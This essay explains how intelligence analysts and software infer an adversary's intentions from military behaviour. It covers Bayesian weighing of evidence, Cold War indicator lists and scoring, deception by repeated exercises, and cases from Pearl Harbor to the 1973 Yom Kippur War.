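# Reading an adversary's intentions from behaviour, and how AI can misread them

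## How behaviour is used as evidence of intention

Governments can seldom read a rival's plans, so they infer them from its behaviour, such as where its troops go, what its ships and aircraft do, and how busy its military radio networks are. Intelligence services call this warning intelligence, which they use to tell leaders whether another state is preparing to attack. Analysts did it by hand for most of the Cold War, but software now does much of the monitoring. The behaviour is hard to interpret because most preparations for an attack also have peaceful uses, and a government that wants surprise will try to make them look peaceful.

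A state that moves 40,000 soldiers to within a day's drive of its neighbour's border may be holding an exercise, trying to frighten the neighbour into a concession, preparing to meet an attack it fears, trying to impress the public at home, or planning to invade. Governments around Taiwan faced a similar problem in May 2024, when China held air and naval exercises shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Dennis Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists political signalling, coercion, deterrence and preparation for conflict as readings that all remained plausible while those governments decided how to respond.

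Soldiers at a border show a state's capability, meaning what it could do with its forces. Its intention is what its leaders plan to do with them, and those plans often depend on circumstances. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, separates expansionist states from opportunistic ones, which would like more power but hold back while they think they would lose a lot by taking it. An opportunistic government might send troops to a border before deciding what to do with them.

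According to an old military rule, intelligence analysts should estimate only an enemy's capabilities, since they can at least count those. Grabo (2002) wrote the textbook *Anticipating Surprise* in the early 1970s, after some twenty-five years of warning work for the US government. She accepts the rule for field commanders, who should prepare for whatever the enemy can do, but rejects it for national leaders, who will always ask what the enemy is going to do. She also doubts that capabilities are easier to estimate than intentions. US analysts considerably overestimated Soviet missile strength in the 1950s, and in late 1950 China probably had at least twice as many troops in Manchuria as most analysts estimated.

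She herself thinks an extraordinary build-up is often "the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states do not ordinarily pay for one unless they expect to use it. That seems right, but a state that only wants to threaten also has to pay for a build-up. And the build-ups she cites, from Korea in 1950 to Czechoslovakia in 1968, ended in military action. To judge how strongly a build-up indicates intent, we would also need to count those that ended without it.

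Strategic warning comes before an attack begins and relies on inferring an adversary's intentions from its preparations. Tactical warning comes once the attack is under way, usually from radar or other sensors. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a Cold War paper on the work of the US National Indications Center, Ramsey and Boerner estimated that tactical warning would give American forces a few hours at most. Strategic warning can come weeks or months ahead, though it need not include a date. The troops at the border are a problem of strategic warning, because nobody has fired and analysts must judge what the movement is for.

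### Three steps from trace to intention

An analyst who concludes from a satellite photograph that an invasion is coming has made three inferences, any of which can be wrong.

The first inference goes from trace to activity. A behavioural trace is an observable record that an activity leaves behind, such as a radio signal, a ship's track or a full car park outside a headquarters. An analyst might see rows of vehicles in a photograph and infer that an armoured division has arrived. But the vehicles may be decoys, the photograph may carry the wrong date, or two reports of one convoy may have been counted as two convoys. An informant may also have invented a report. A report of an event that did not happen is a sensor error, and for this purpose the informant counts as a sensor. A division can also move without anyone collecting a trace of it, as must have happened with much of the Chinese force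 in Manchuria.

The next inference is from activity to anomaly. An anomaly is activity that departs from the baseline, which is the record or model of what the rival normally does. If the division trains at that border every September, its arrival in January is an anomaly. This inference fails when the baseline is too short to include last year's exercise, or when normal behaviour has changed. Grabo describes how analysts who look mainly at the latest reports can be misled. An attacker may finish most of the visible preparations early, so that new signs stop appearing ten days or two weeks before the attack, while the threat holds steady or grows. An observer who compares this week only with last week would see little new activity and could miss the army already in position, which a comparison with the same week a year earlier would reveal. A rival can also shift the baseline deliberately,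 for instance by holding so many exercises that observers stop reacting to them.

The last inference, from anomaly to intention, is the hardest. An observer who sees troops where they are not usually present must still decide whether they are there for an exercise, a threat, defence, show or an invasion. Ramsey and Boerner listed "diplomatic crisis with no military intent" alongside surprise attack as a possible explanation. They noted that new codes on Soviet military networks might protect preparations for an attack, but might equally mean several other things. An observer misreads behaviour that really occurred by assigning it the wrong intention, such as by taking an exercise for an invasion or an invasion for an exercise. Phua places the main limit of military AI at the step from anomaly to intention, because software can classify patterns and flag anomalies in seconds, but weighing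 competing explanations is much harder to speed up.

In China's entry into the Korean War, which Grabo treats as a classic case, the last inference failed after the first two had largely succeeded. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials stated China's intention conditionally, telling the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would enter Korea if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South. On 15 October President Truman and General MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, met on Wake Island, and both arrived believing that China was unlikely to intervene. By about 26 October Chinese soldiers were in Korea, and American troops fought them, took prisoners and identified their units. Washington and MacArthur's headquarters both accepted that a substantial build-up was under way, even if they underestimated its size. American and UN forces still advanced towards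 the Chinese border until a massive Chinese offensive struck them on 26 November. The commanders' main mistake was misjudging what the Chinese soldiers were there to do, though a better count of them might have helped.

A second, independent sensor will often expose a sensor error, but it helps much less with a misreading, because more photographs of a division that really is at the border will mostly confirm its location. Grabo has analysts distinguish the two problems in their wording, using "if true, this indicates" for a report that may be false and "it suggests" for a confirmed event whose meaning is unclear.

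Both faults can produce a false alarm, which is a warning of attack when nobody is preparing or making one. They can also produce a miss, which is a real attack that nobody warned of or for which leaders did not accept the warning they had. Korea was a miss of the second kind. On 15 November, a US interagency committee reached a judgement that, in Grabo's assessment, gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention, but nobody ordered the advance to stop. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to sorting warnings into plain successes and failures, and Korea is a fair example of the difficulty.

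### Weighing a piece of evidence

Charles Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, a CIA article, describes warning as a matter of assigning probabilities to hypotheses. His example comes from August 1969. One hypothesis was that the Soviet Union would try within the next month to destroy China's young nuclear capability, and the other was that it would not. Once the alternatives are that definite, an analyst can use Bayes' rule, a theorem that says how far a new piece of evidence should change an opinion. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, reported on a trial in which analysts used the rule in its odds form:

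odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not. An earlier CIA article, *Theorem for Prediction*, describes it as the weight of the evidence.

Before the troops moved to the border, an analyst put the odds of an invasion this season at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent (all numbers here are invented). The analyst judges that the rival would mass troops like this in eight cases out of ten if it meant to invade, and in two out of ten if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The troop movement makes an invasion more likely than before, but still less likely than not.

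Now the rival brings field hospitals forward. Suppose that, with the troops already in place, it would do this six times in ten before an invasion and one time in ten otherwise. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 24 to 9 and the probability to about 73 per cent. These estimates take the troops as given because the two signs may overlap. If large exercises usually include field hospitals, the hospitals add little to the evidence from the troops, and a ratio of 6 would count the same fact twice.

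The same arithmetic shows how sensor error weakens evidence. Suppose the source that reported the troops never misses a real massing, but reports a false one a fifth of the time when there is none. The report then has a probability of 0.84 if an invasion is coming and 0.36 if it is not, so the ratio drops from 4 to about 2.3. An unreliable report of an alarming event can therefore be weaker evidence than a reliable report of a mildly unusual one.

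Bayes' rule gives a probability, but deciding when to raise the alarm also requires a threshold, the score or probability above which a system gives a warning or a decision-maker acts. A government with a threshold of 25 per cent would act on seeing the troops, while one with a threshold of 50 per cent would wait until it also saw the hospitals. For any given quality of evidence, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how expensive or disruptive the response is and how others will see it. A government may reasonably order more reconnaissance flights at a probability that would not justify calling up reservists.

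The rule also doesn't supply the starting odds. A second analyst who began at 1 to 99 and agreed with the first about both pieces of evidence would end at 24 to 99, or about 20 per cent. The rarer attacks are, the more the starting odds affect the answer. In the trial that Zlotnick described, a computer carried the odds forward from the previous round, so analysts could judge each new item without restating the odds or reassessing the whole case.

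People weigh evidence less systematically outside such trials. Yarhi-Milo studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders tended to rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side in person, and sometimes ignored actions that had required considerable sacrifice from the adversary. Intelligence agencies relied on evidence about the adversary's weapons, which they knew best. Two observers may therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds, and more evidence may not lead them to agree. Her study explains why readings differ, but she did not assess which observers judged the adversary correctly, so it doesn't show how often such readings are wrong.

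### Signals and indices

The inferences described so far assume that the rival does not know it is being watched. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis considered the harder case, in which it does know, and distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something an actor sends for others to read, such as a foreign ministry's statement that the troops are on exercise. An index is behaviour that observers trust because it seems hard to fake. In *Robert Jervis* (2000), a profile of Jervis's work, Jack Snyder explains that an index is hard to fake because the actor would have to give up too much to do so, or because the behaviour is too much a part of what the actor is.

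Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals, but the match is only rough. A government may call up reservists at great expense to look resolute, and that is still a signal in the sense used here, because the government wants others to notice it.

The likelihood ratio shows why observers discount signals that are easy to fake. A government would say it was holding an exercise whether that was true or it was about to invade, so the statement has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. An essay in War on the Rocks says that discounting leaders' public statements was often defensible in the past, because nationalist rhetoric is noisy and leaders frequently misrepresent their timing and means.

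Indices are better evidence, but they depend on the observer's theory of how the rival works. Yarhi-Milo uses the example of social unrest. An observer who believes that governments start wars to distract their own citizens will treat unrest in the rival's cities as an index of aggression, and a fairly safe one, since hardly any government would stage riots against itself to mislead foreigners. An observer who does not believe the theory will not treat the unrest as evidence of aggression.

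An index loses value once the actor knows that others are watching it. Field hospitals had a likelihood ratio of 6 because invaders usually sent them and others seldom did. If the rival learns that its neighbour looks for hospitals, it can hide them before a real invasion and send them when it is bluffing. If hospitals then appear in three out of ten invasions and two out of ten other cases, the ratio falls to 1.5. An observer who sees hospitals but has not noticed the change will still multiply the odds of invasion by 6. Intelligence services therefore have good reason to keep secret which signs they rely on.

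In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev points out that a strong state in a crisis has two conflicting motives. It wants its opponent to see its strength, because that brings a better bargain, but if war comes, it would rather the opponent had thought it weak. In his mathematical model of crisis bargaining, a strong state may therefore pretend to be weak, so a lack of visible preparation is poor evidence that it does not intend to fight.

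Expense makes this kind of manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out. Bombing should be good evidence of where an army means to land, since each bomb costs money and risks an aircrew. Yet after the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, they kept bombing around Calais, dropping two bombs there for every one in Normandy. The German high command believed that Normandy was a feint, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais. Grabo uses the build-up to the same invasion to argue that intentions are often plain, since nobody looking across the Channel that spring could have doubted that an invasion was coming. She is right that the invasion was obvious. The Allies had no hope of hiding it, so they concentrated on hiding where they would land.

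## 1941 to the 1960s: lists of warning signs and the first attempt to score them

In late 1941 American officials expected an attack but looked for it in the wrong place, much as the German command did in 1944. They could read Japanese codes and predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments, but not the carrier raid of 7 December on Pearl Harbor, the US naval base in Hawaii.

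In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed what each part of the US government knew before the raid. She argued that true signals of the attack were buried in noise. A signal here is evidence of the coming attack, whether or not anyone meant to send it, and noise is evidence that points elsewhere. In 1941 the noise pointed to a Japanese attack on Siberia or an advance southward. The true signals were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of them, and secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them. The signals look obvious now because we know which ones to look for.

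Noise can include sound evidence, such as the signs that Japan would advance southward. Japan did so, attacking Malaya and the Philippines within hours of the raid on Hawaii. But those signs gave analysts a satisfactory explanation of Japan's preparations and little reason to look for a second target.

Better sorting would have solved only part of the problem. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier alerts that came to nothing had made America less vigilant, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blames "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watched for a few familiar dangers whether or not they were likely.

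Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a Bayesian model of the weeks before the raid and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence also carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. A fleet that stops transmitting may be in port, or it may be at sea and hiding. An office that only collects reports can easily overlook this kind of evidence, because nobody reports a message that never arrived. Blum and Paté-Cornell also argue that an attack on Hawaii could have been fairly improbable and still worth a warning, because the damage would be so great. They chose their numbers knowing that the attack had happened, and an analyst in 1941 might have chosen quite different ones.

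### The National Indications Center

Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, says Pearl Harbor did more than anything else to end the belief that wars begin with a declaration or some other conventional warning. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter in a history of Cold War warning, traces the organised search for warning signs to a checklist that British analysts drew up around the time of the communist coup in Prague in 1948. They wanted to judge what the Soviet Union meant to do in East Germany. American officials expanded the idea into a list of 112 signs, which the British then cut to 81.

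By the spring of 1950 two American groups were compiling such signs, and both worried that the communist states were preparing to attack somewhere. Grabo thinks policymakers probably never saw their reports. North Korea invaded the South that June. The US government then formalised the work under a Watch Committee of senior officers from the main intelligence agencies, and in 1954 it gave the committee a permanent staff, the National Indications Center.

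Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* describes the Center in 1959, when it had a staff of 25. The staff assembled an agenda on Monday, the committee argued over the evidence for two or three hours on Wednesday, and a printed report went out on Friday. In a crisis, the committee could send a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being called together. The weekly routine addressed part of Wohlstetter's complaint, because people from different agencies now had to look at the same evidence together.

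Their main tool was a list of indicators, which are types of action that an adversary would be expected to take if it were preparing to attack. An observed occurrence of one is an indication. Ramsey and Boerner give the example of "Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels", which became an indication when a Soviet Tu-95 bomber flew over the American carrier Constellation. By the early 1960s the Center's list held 123 indicators: 28 on forces that could strike another continent, 62 on other military activity and 33 on civilian life. (The KGB, the Soviet security service, later used a list of 292.) Some of the signs Patton had in mind were ordinary. For example, an embassy employee in Moscow might notice that some underground stations had closed and that the fire engines had left their usual posts, which together could mean that the city was preparing for air raids.

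A list of this kind helps analysts remember the possibility of an unlikely attack, but it also determines in advance what they look for. Patton wanted his colleagues to start by assuming that the communist states were seeking a good moment to attack, and always to treat a military exercise as a deployment or a rehearsal. He knew that specialists trained this way might raise false alarms, and trusted the committee's discussions to restrain them. The attitude makes sense if a missed warning could mean a nuclear attack. But it leads analysts to rate war as more likely before they have any evidence, and to distrust the most common innocent explanation for troop movements, that they are part of an exercise.

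CIA officials pointed out a second source of false warnings within months of the 1954 reorganisation. A Soviet alert might be a response to something American forces had just done, and watchers who did not know about the American move could mistake it for preparation to attack. The military chiefs were reluctant to share their war plans, but the National Security Council eventually agreed to tell the Watch Committee about significant American operations.

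### Scoring the indicators

Analysts at the Center compared incoming evidence with a pattern they carried in their heads, and the pattern could change from week to week. In 1963 *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, published the experiment in which Ramsey and Boerner tried to write the patterns down as numbers. They began with seven hypotheses:

- premeditated surprise attack
- pre-emptive attack
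- escalation from limited to general war
- limited war
- guerrilla warfare
- diplomatic crisis with no military intent
- military suppression of internal conflicts

They then chose 28 of the 123 indicators and asked five people experienced in warning to rate each one against each hypothesis. A rating of +2 meant the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, 0 meant it had no influence, and -2 meant it counted strongly against the hypothesis. Each judge made 196 ratings. The judges agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. Their written reasons showed that some of them had understood the hypotheses differently.

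Ramsey and Boerner responded by defining an attack by seven components, including the attacker, the weapons and the degree of surprise. Choosing one option for each component gives 594,000 hypotheses, but they thought fewer than fifty were plausible. They kept the original seven hypotheses for the rest of the experiment.

The ratings give every hypothesis a profile. Ramsey and Boerner illustrated this with three imaginary indicators and three hypotheses:

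| | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indicator 1 | -1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Indicator 2 | -1.5 | -0.5 | 0.0 |
| Indicator 3 | -0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If each column is a point in space, the ordinary distance formula measures how different two profiles are. One subtracts the ratings row by row, squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root:

H2 to H3: √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) ≈ 0.7

H1 to H2: √(1.5² + 1.0² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.7

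H1 to H3: √(2.0² + 1.5² + 2.0²) ≈ 3.2

H2 and H3 are close together, and H1 is far from both. Indicator 3 has the same rating, 1.5, for H2 and H3, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. Suppose H2 is a bluff, H3 is an invasion and indicator 3 is the massing of troops. An analyst who sees the troops can almost rule out H1, but has no more reason than before to think an invasion is likelier than a bluff, however clear the photographs are. Only the other two indicators can help the analyst choose between them, and their ratings for H2 and H3 differ by just half a point each.

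For the real analysis, Ramsey and Boerner cut the indicators to eight: bombers and tankers moving to forward bases, expanded submarine barriers, new codes, tighter security, a pause in tactical flying for maintenance, consultations between Moscow, Peking and their allies, a sudden softening of propaganda, and cancelled visits by Soviet scientists. When they averaged the five judges' ratings, limited war and guerrilla war had the most similar profiles.

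The seven profiles each had eight numbers, so plotting them directly would have taken eight dimensions. To map them in two, an IBM 709 computer calculated eight new axes, each a weighted sum of all eight indicators. One axis held 52% of the information in the profiles and another held 24%, so a map using those two kept 76%. On the 52% axis, the allied consultations moved a hypothesis to the right, while submarine barriers, softer propaganda and new codes moved it to the left.

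Limited war, guerrilla war and internal suppression, the three smaller conflicts, formed a cluster on the right of the map. Surprise attack and pre-emptive attack were on the left, with escalation about midway between them and the cluster. The diplomatic crisis was closer to the cluster than any two hypotheses outside the cluster were to each other. On these ratings, a crisis with no military intent resembled a limited war more than a surprise attack resembled a pre-emptive one. That similarity could make it hard for a government to tell whether its neighbour is bluffing.

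### What the scores left out

The 76% figure measures how much of the difference between seven sets of opinions a flat map preserves, not how accurate the method is. Ramsey and Boerner did not score any past crisis to see whether the method picked the right explanation, so the experiment showed only that experienced people held fairly consistent views about what each kind of war would look like. Their claim that the validity of the approach "seems to have been established" goes too far.

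Ramsey and Boerner were most encouraged that the map agreed with their intuition about what each indicator meant. They had attributed the low position of the limited-war cluster to the maintenance pause, reasoning that a small war would use tactical aircraft. Quibble, a reader of the journal, soon pointed out in *Study in Indications Methodology* that the judges had rated the pause as evidence against all three hypotheses in the cluster. He suspected that timing had caused the confusion, since a pause makes an air force less available while it lasts and readier afterwards. Ramsey and Boerner conceded the point and found two more of their explanations that contradicted the ratings. They maintained that the profiles were still distinct, which is true, but the episode suggests that people can find a plausible explanation for almost any position on such a map.

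They acknowledged other weaknesses. The judges considered each indicator alone, although analysts in practice weigh them together. The wording did not specify dates, places or quantities, and words such as "abnormally" and "unusually" depend on a baseline that the list did not supply. The ratings also did not account for how often an indicator occurs or how likely anyone is to detect it.

These last omissions matter. An action that precedes nearly every attack may look like a +2, but it is hardly evidence if it also happens in most quiet months. And how much the absence of a warning sign lowers the odds of attack depends on how likely the sign was to be detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet navy would expand its submarine barriers before nine attacks in ten and never otherwise. Detecting no expansion would cut the odds of attack to 10% of their earlier value if American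 sensors always noticed one, but only to 91% if they noticed one time in ten.

Ramsey and Boerner also suggested grouping indicators by how easily the communist states could manipulate them. This was a sensible suggestion, because a government can soften its propaganda in a day and give up almost nothing, yet softer propaganda had a larger coefficient on the main axis than new codes did. The judges may well have been right that an attacker would try to lull its victim, but one would also expect softer propaganda from a government trying to calm a crisis.

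The most serious gap was that none of the seven hypotheses was an ordinary exercise or a defensive measure. Two of the 28 indicators were unusually large manoeuvres, but the judges had no column for rating them as only manoeuvres. Ramsey and Boerner remarked that a Soviet Union merely defending itself would probably produce a different pattern, but they did not test this. A scoring system whose only hypotheses are conflicts and crises has to match every observation to one of them.

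### The CIA tries Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule accounts directly for how often an indicator occurs when no attack is coming. In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence began using it to replay recent crises. Laboratory work at the University of Michigan had suggested that people need help combining evidence. Zlotnick reports in *A Theorem for Prediction* that students there read a series of events and judged how strongly each one pointed to war. When their judgements together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the students typically gave odds of 2 to 1, and when the judgements implied 19 to 1 for peace, they gave about 6 to 1.

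The first CIA test to be completed concerned the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Before 1962, more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles on the island, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. The test began with the odds as of January 1962, set at 10 to 1 against a Soviet shipment of strategic missiles. For each later event, the analyst estimated a likelihood ratio and rated the source's reliability. In the simplest case, the ratio was raised to the power of the reliability rating, which moved it closer to 1. Talk among Cubans that their country would soon be the "buckle" in a belt of bases had a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, so it raised the odds of a shipment by a factor of only about 1.2. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow lowered the odds by nearly as much.

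By mid-September the odds against had fallen to 3 to 1, which agreed with the official estimate published at the time. By the end of the first week of October they were even, about a week before American aircraft photographed the missile sites. This is impressive, but the CIA did the calculation in 1967, and it is hard to weigh a rumour about a belt of bases as evidence once you know what came of it. The result also depended on the starting odds. Had they been 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have brought them only to 10 to 1 against by October. Zlotnick recognised this and suggested that the best an analyst could do might be to report how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

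A trial on current events avoids hindsight, and Fisk ran one in September 1969, when a Soviet attack on China seemed possible. Six senior analysts began by putting the probability of an attack at between 20 and 85 per cent. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced them. For each event on the combined list, they estimated the probability that it had happened, its probability if an attack was coming, and its probability if none was. A calculation then turned these answers into a second, Bayesian estimate.

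No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate had stayed below the intuitive one throughout and so was more accurate. The analyst who had started at 85 per cent had a Bayesian estimate that was always higher than his intuitive one. One quiet month is not enough to tell which method is better, since a person who said "no attack" every week without reading anything would have beaten them all. Fisk himself put more weight on the written record. In it, for instance, one analyst considered the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another thought it strong evidence against war. Such disagreements had been almost impossible to identify before the trial.

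The same difficulty arose when the method came into regular use. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes reports that the CIA's Office of Political Research produced in the mid-1970s on possible wars in Vietnam, between China and the Soviet Union, and in the Middle East. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuitions did and were generally right, but none of the hypothesised attacks occurred while the analysts were scoring them. Some participants also adjusted their ratings to get the answer they wanted, though this became rare once the published charts no longer showed who had made each estimate.

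Troops at a border can be hard to interpret even for an honest analyst using a correct formula. In his 1970 paper, Zlotnick imagined a large state that threatens a small neighbour for months and then moves its army forward. By then nobody expects it to leave the neighbour alone, so the only realistic alternative to invasion is extreme pressure short of invasion, which would also involve moving troops. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the troop movement barely changes the odds of invasion, even though it is the most alarming news of the crisis.

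## 1968 to 1980: attacks hidden inside routine exercises

Zlotnick's imaginary crisis closely resembles what happened to Czechoslovakia in 1968. For months the Soviet Union pressured its small ally, whose new leader, Alexander Dubcek, was allowing freer speech and loosening the Communist Party's hold on government. It also moved troops towards the country and described most of the movements as exercises.

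The CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, a collection of declassified papers with a historian's overview, shows how much American analysts could see before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In May they reported Soviet troops heading south from Krakow and judged that Moscow was doing "some saber-rattling". In June the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held a command exercise inside Czechoslovakia, and some of the troops stayed afterwards. On 23 July a supply exercise called Niemen began, for which the Soviet army recalled reservists, took transport from the civilian economy and mobilised units from Latvia to Ukraine. An air defence exercise ran from 11 to 20 August. Late on the 20th Soviet airborne troops seized Prague airport, and some 250,000 soldiers followed.

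At the start of August 1968, a CIA office warned that Soviet commanders were ready to intervene in Czechoslovakia if their political leaders wanted it. Most American analysts still expected restraint. In *Deception*, a 1972 talk to military planners, Davis and Grabo partly blamed conditioning, the repetition of a harmless activity until the observer stops treating it as a sign of attack. The Soviet Union had announced its large exercises for years, and some exercise had always taken place at the announced time and place. Analysts therefore accepted the 1968 announcements. Even after the invasion, some post-mortems still treated the exercises as real events, using scenarios taken entirely from the Soviet press. Years of accurate announcements would produce this effect even if nobody in Moscow had planned it.

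Conditioning explains only part of the surprise. The CIA overview dates the decision to invade to 18 August, so for much of the month there was no decision to detect. Earlier in August the Soviet press had stopped attacking Czechoslovakia and most of the Politburo had gone on holiday. An analyst who said on 10 August that Moscow had not decided to invade would apparently have been right, even though the invasion came ten days later. The conditional warning from the start of the month was about as good as the evidence allowed.

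On 20 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told President Johnson that an emergency Politburo meeting probably meant invasion. Johnson answered that the meeting was "to talk about us". He knew that the American and Soviet governments were about to announce arms talks, and Helms did not. The most revealing photographs, taken by an American satellite, showed Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but the film came back to earth only after the invasion.

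### Egypt, Syria and Israel in 1973

Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the 1967 war, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Most Israeli soldiers were reservists. Calling them up and moving them to the front normally took weeks, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on*, and at least days, so Israel's defence depended on early warning.

Israel's military intelligence service, under Major General Eli Zeira, assumed that Egypt would not resume the war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this theory "the conception". Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, named 1971 the "Year of Decision" but did nothing, then threatened war again in 1972. Because of these repeated threats, Israeli intelligence considered him "a case of crying wolf" by 1973, according to Jewish Virtual Library's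 *Israel Military Intelligence*.

That spring Egypt massed troops, tanks, artillery and bridging equipment beside the canal. *Exercises and a lack of confidence building measures* (Corporal Frisk, 2016) notes that the build-up also included Libyan and Iraqi fighter squadrons. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing for war. Zeira discounted the evidence and doubted that war was coming. None came, so he looked like a better judge than Dayan and Elazar.

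*The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* uses minutes from the time to dispute the usual account that Israel also carried out an expensive mobilisation that spring and became reluctant to order another. It argues that Israel called up reservists for an Independence Day parade, and that its military preparations were for the longer term. The foreign aircraft mattered more, because their arrival met the conception's condition for an Egyptian attack. If that is right, the conception had already failed in April, and analysts who relied on it again in October needed another reason to trust it, which a summer without war may have given them.

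Egypt kept holding exercises, and histories of the war usually count about twenty call-ups of reservists between January and October 1973, though the figure depends on what is counted. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, says that the manoeuvres tested Egyptian commanders, measured how fast Israel responded, and were meant to force repeated Israeli alerts until Israel got used to them. The exercises were therefore both real training and a deception, so an Israeli analyst who called them training would have been partly correct.

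The last exercise in the series, Tahrir-41, was the actual attack. The September call-up alarmed Israel, but on 4 October the Egyptian media reported that 20,000 reservists had gone home, and officers received leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca. Egyptian planners knew that Israel was watching the pilgrims, according to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026). They were supplying everyday evidence, which observers tend to trust more than official statements.

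Israeli analysts explained Syria's build-up as fear of an Israeli attack. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an opinion piece, cites a later army inquiry which found that Egypt and Syria knew how much weight Israel gave to their fear and fed Israel false reports of it. A defensive explanation is especially useful to an attacker because more troops at the border appear to confirm it.

Other signs were harder to explain. The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse* recounts that reconnaissance photographs developed two days before Yom Kippur, the Jewish holy day on which the war began, astonished the Israeli command. Soviet aircraft began evacuating advisers' families from Egypt and Syria. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front, which *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) treats as deliberate risk management. Zeira still rated the probability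 of war as very low. Overnight an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. The attack came at about 2 p.m. on 6 October, when the reserves had barely begun to assemble.

Washington was no better prepared. The OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* reports that the Israeli government, the State Department's intelligence bureau and two other American intelligence agencies had all assured Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that no attack was coming. American analysts relied on Israeli assessments, so the agreement among the four was weaker evidence than four independent judgements would have been.

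Israel appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission, which first reported in April 1974, found that military intelligence had plenty of warning evidence but had explained it away because senior analysts clung to the conception after it had stopped fitting the facts. It also criticised Zeira for promising the army, without any basis, enough notice to mobilise in good order. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer, had written at the start of October that the exercise might be cover for war, but his superior did not pass the paper to headquarters. The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers.

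Its findings make it hard to tell how much the Egyptian deception achieved, because analysts who were sure that Egypt would not attack might have dismissed the build-up without it. Deceivers can also misjudge how much their deception achieved. In 1944 the Allies staged a threat to Norway and concluded that the ruse had worked when decoded messages showed that German troops were staying there, but Hitler was keeping them there for other reasons.

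### How repetition changes the odds

Suppose a call-up of reservists precedes 90% of attacks and occurs in 5% of months when no attack follows. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. If the probability of an attack in a given month is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. A call-up raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%, which could well justify an alert.

The adversary now begins to hold exercises, and call-ups occur in 60% of months without an attack. Only one input has changed:

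| Call-ups in months without attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack after a call-up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18 | 15% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |

The adversary has hidden nothing, yet the sign has lost nearly all its value.

Software that updates its baseline would learn this as readily as a person. A program might estimate the normal rate of call-ups from the last 20 months. With one call-up in that period, it would calculate a ratio of 18. With four, the ratio would be 4.5, and with twelve, 1.5. The counts would be correct, but it would be wrong to treat the low ratio as reassurance. A ratio near 1 keeps the estimated chance of attack close to its starting value of 1%, but the count doesn't show that 1% is still the right starting point. A state that pays for twelve call-ups may well have become more likely to attack.

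A program trained to predict attacks directly from those 20 months would do worse. None of the twelve call-ups in its data led to an attack, so it could learn that a call-up means peace.

A longer memory helps somewhat. If the program also kept the previous 100 months, with call-ups in five of them, it would count call-ups in 17 of 120 months. The ratio would then be about 6.4, and a call-up would give a probability of about 6%. But the program would take years to adjust to a harmless change in the adversary's training, and would raise false alarms until it did.

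According to the US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, German forces jammed British radar at the same time every day in early 1942 until its operators put the interference down to the atmosphere. On 12 February three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest under cover of the jamming, which should have alerted the operators but by then seemed normal to them.

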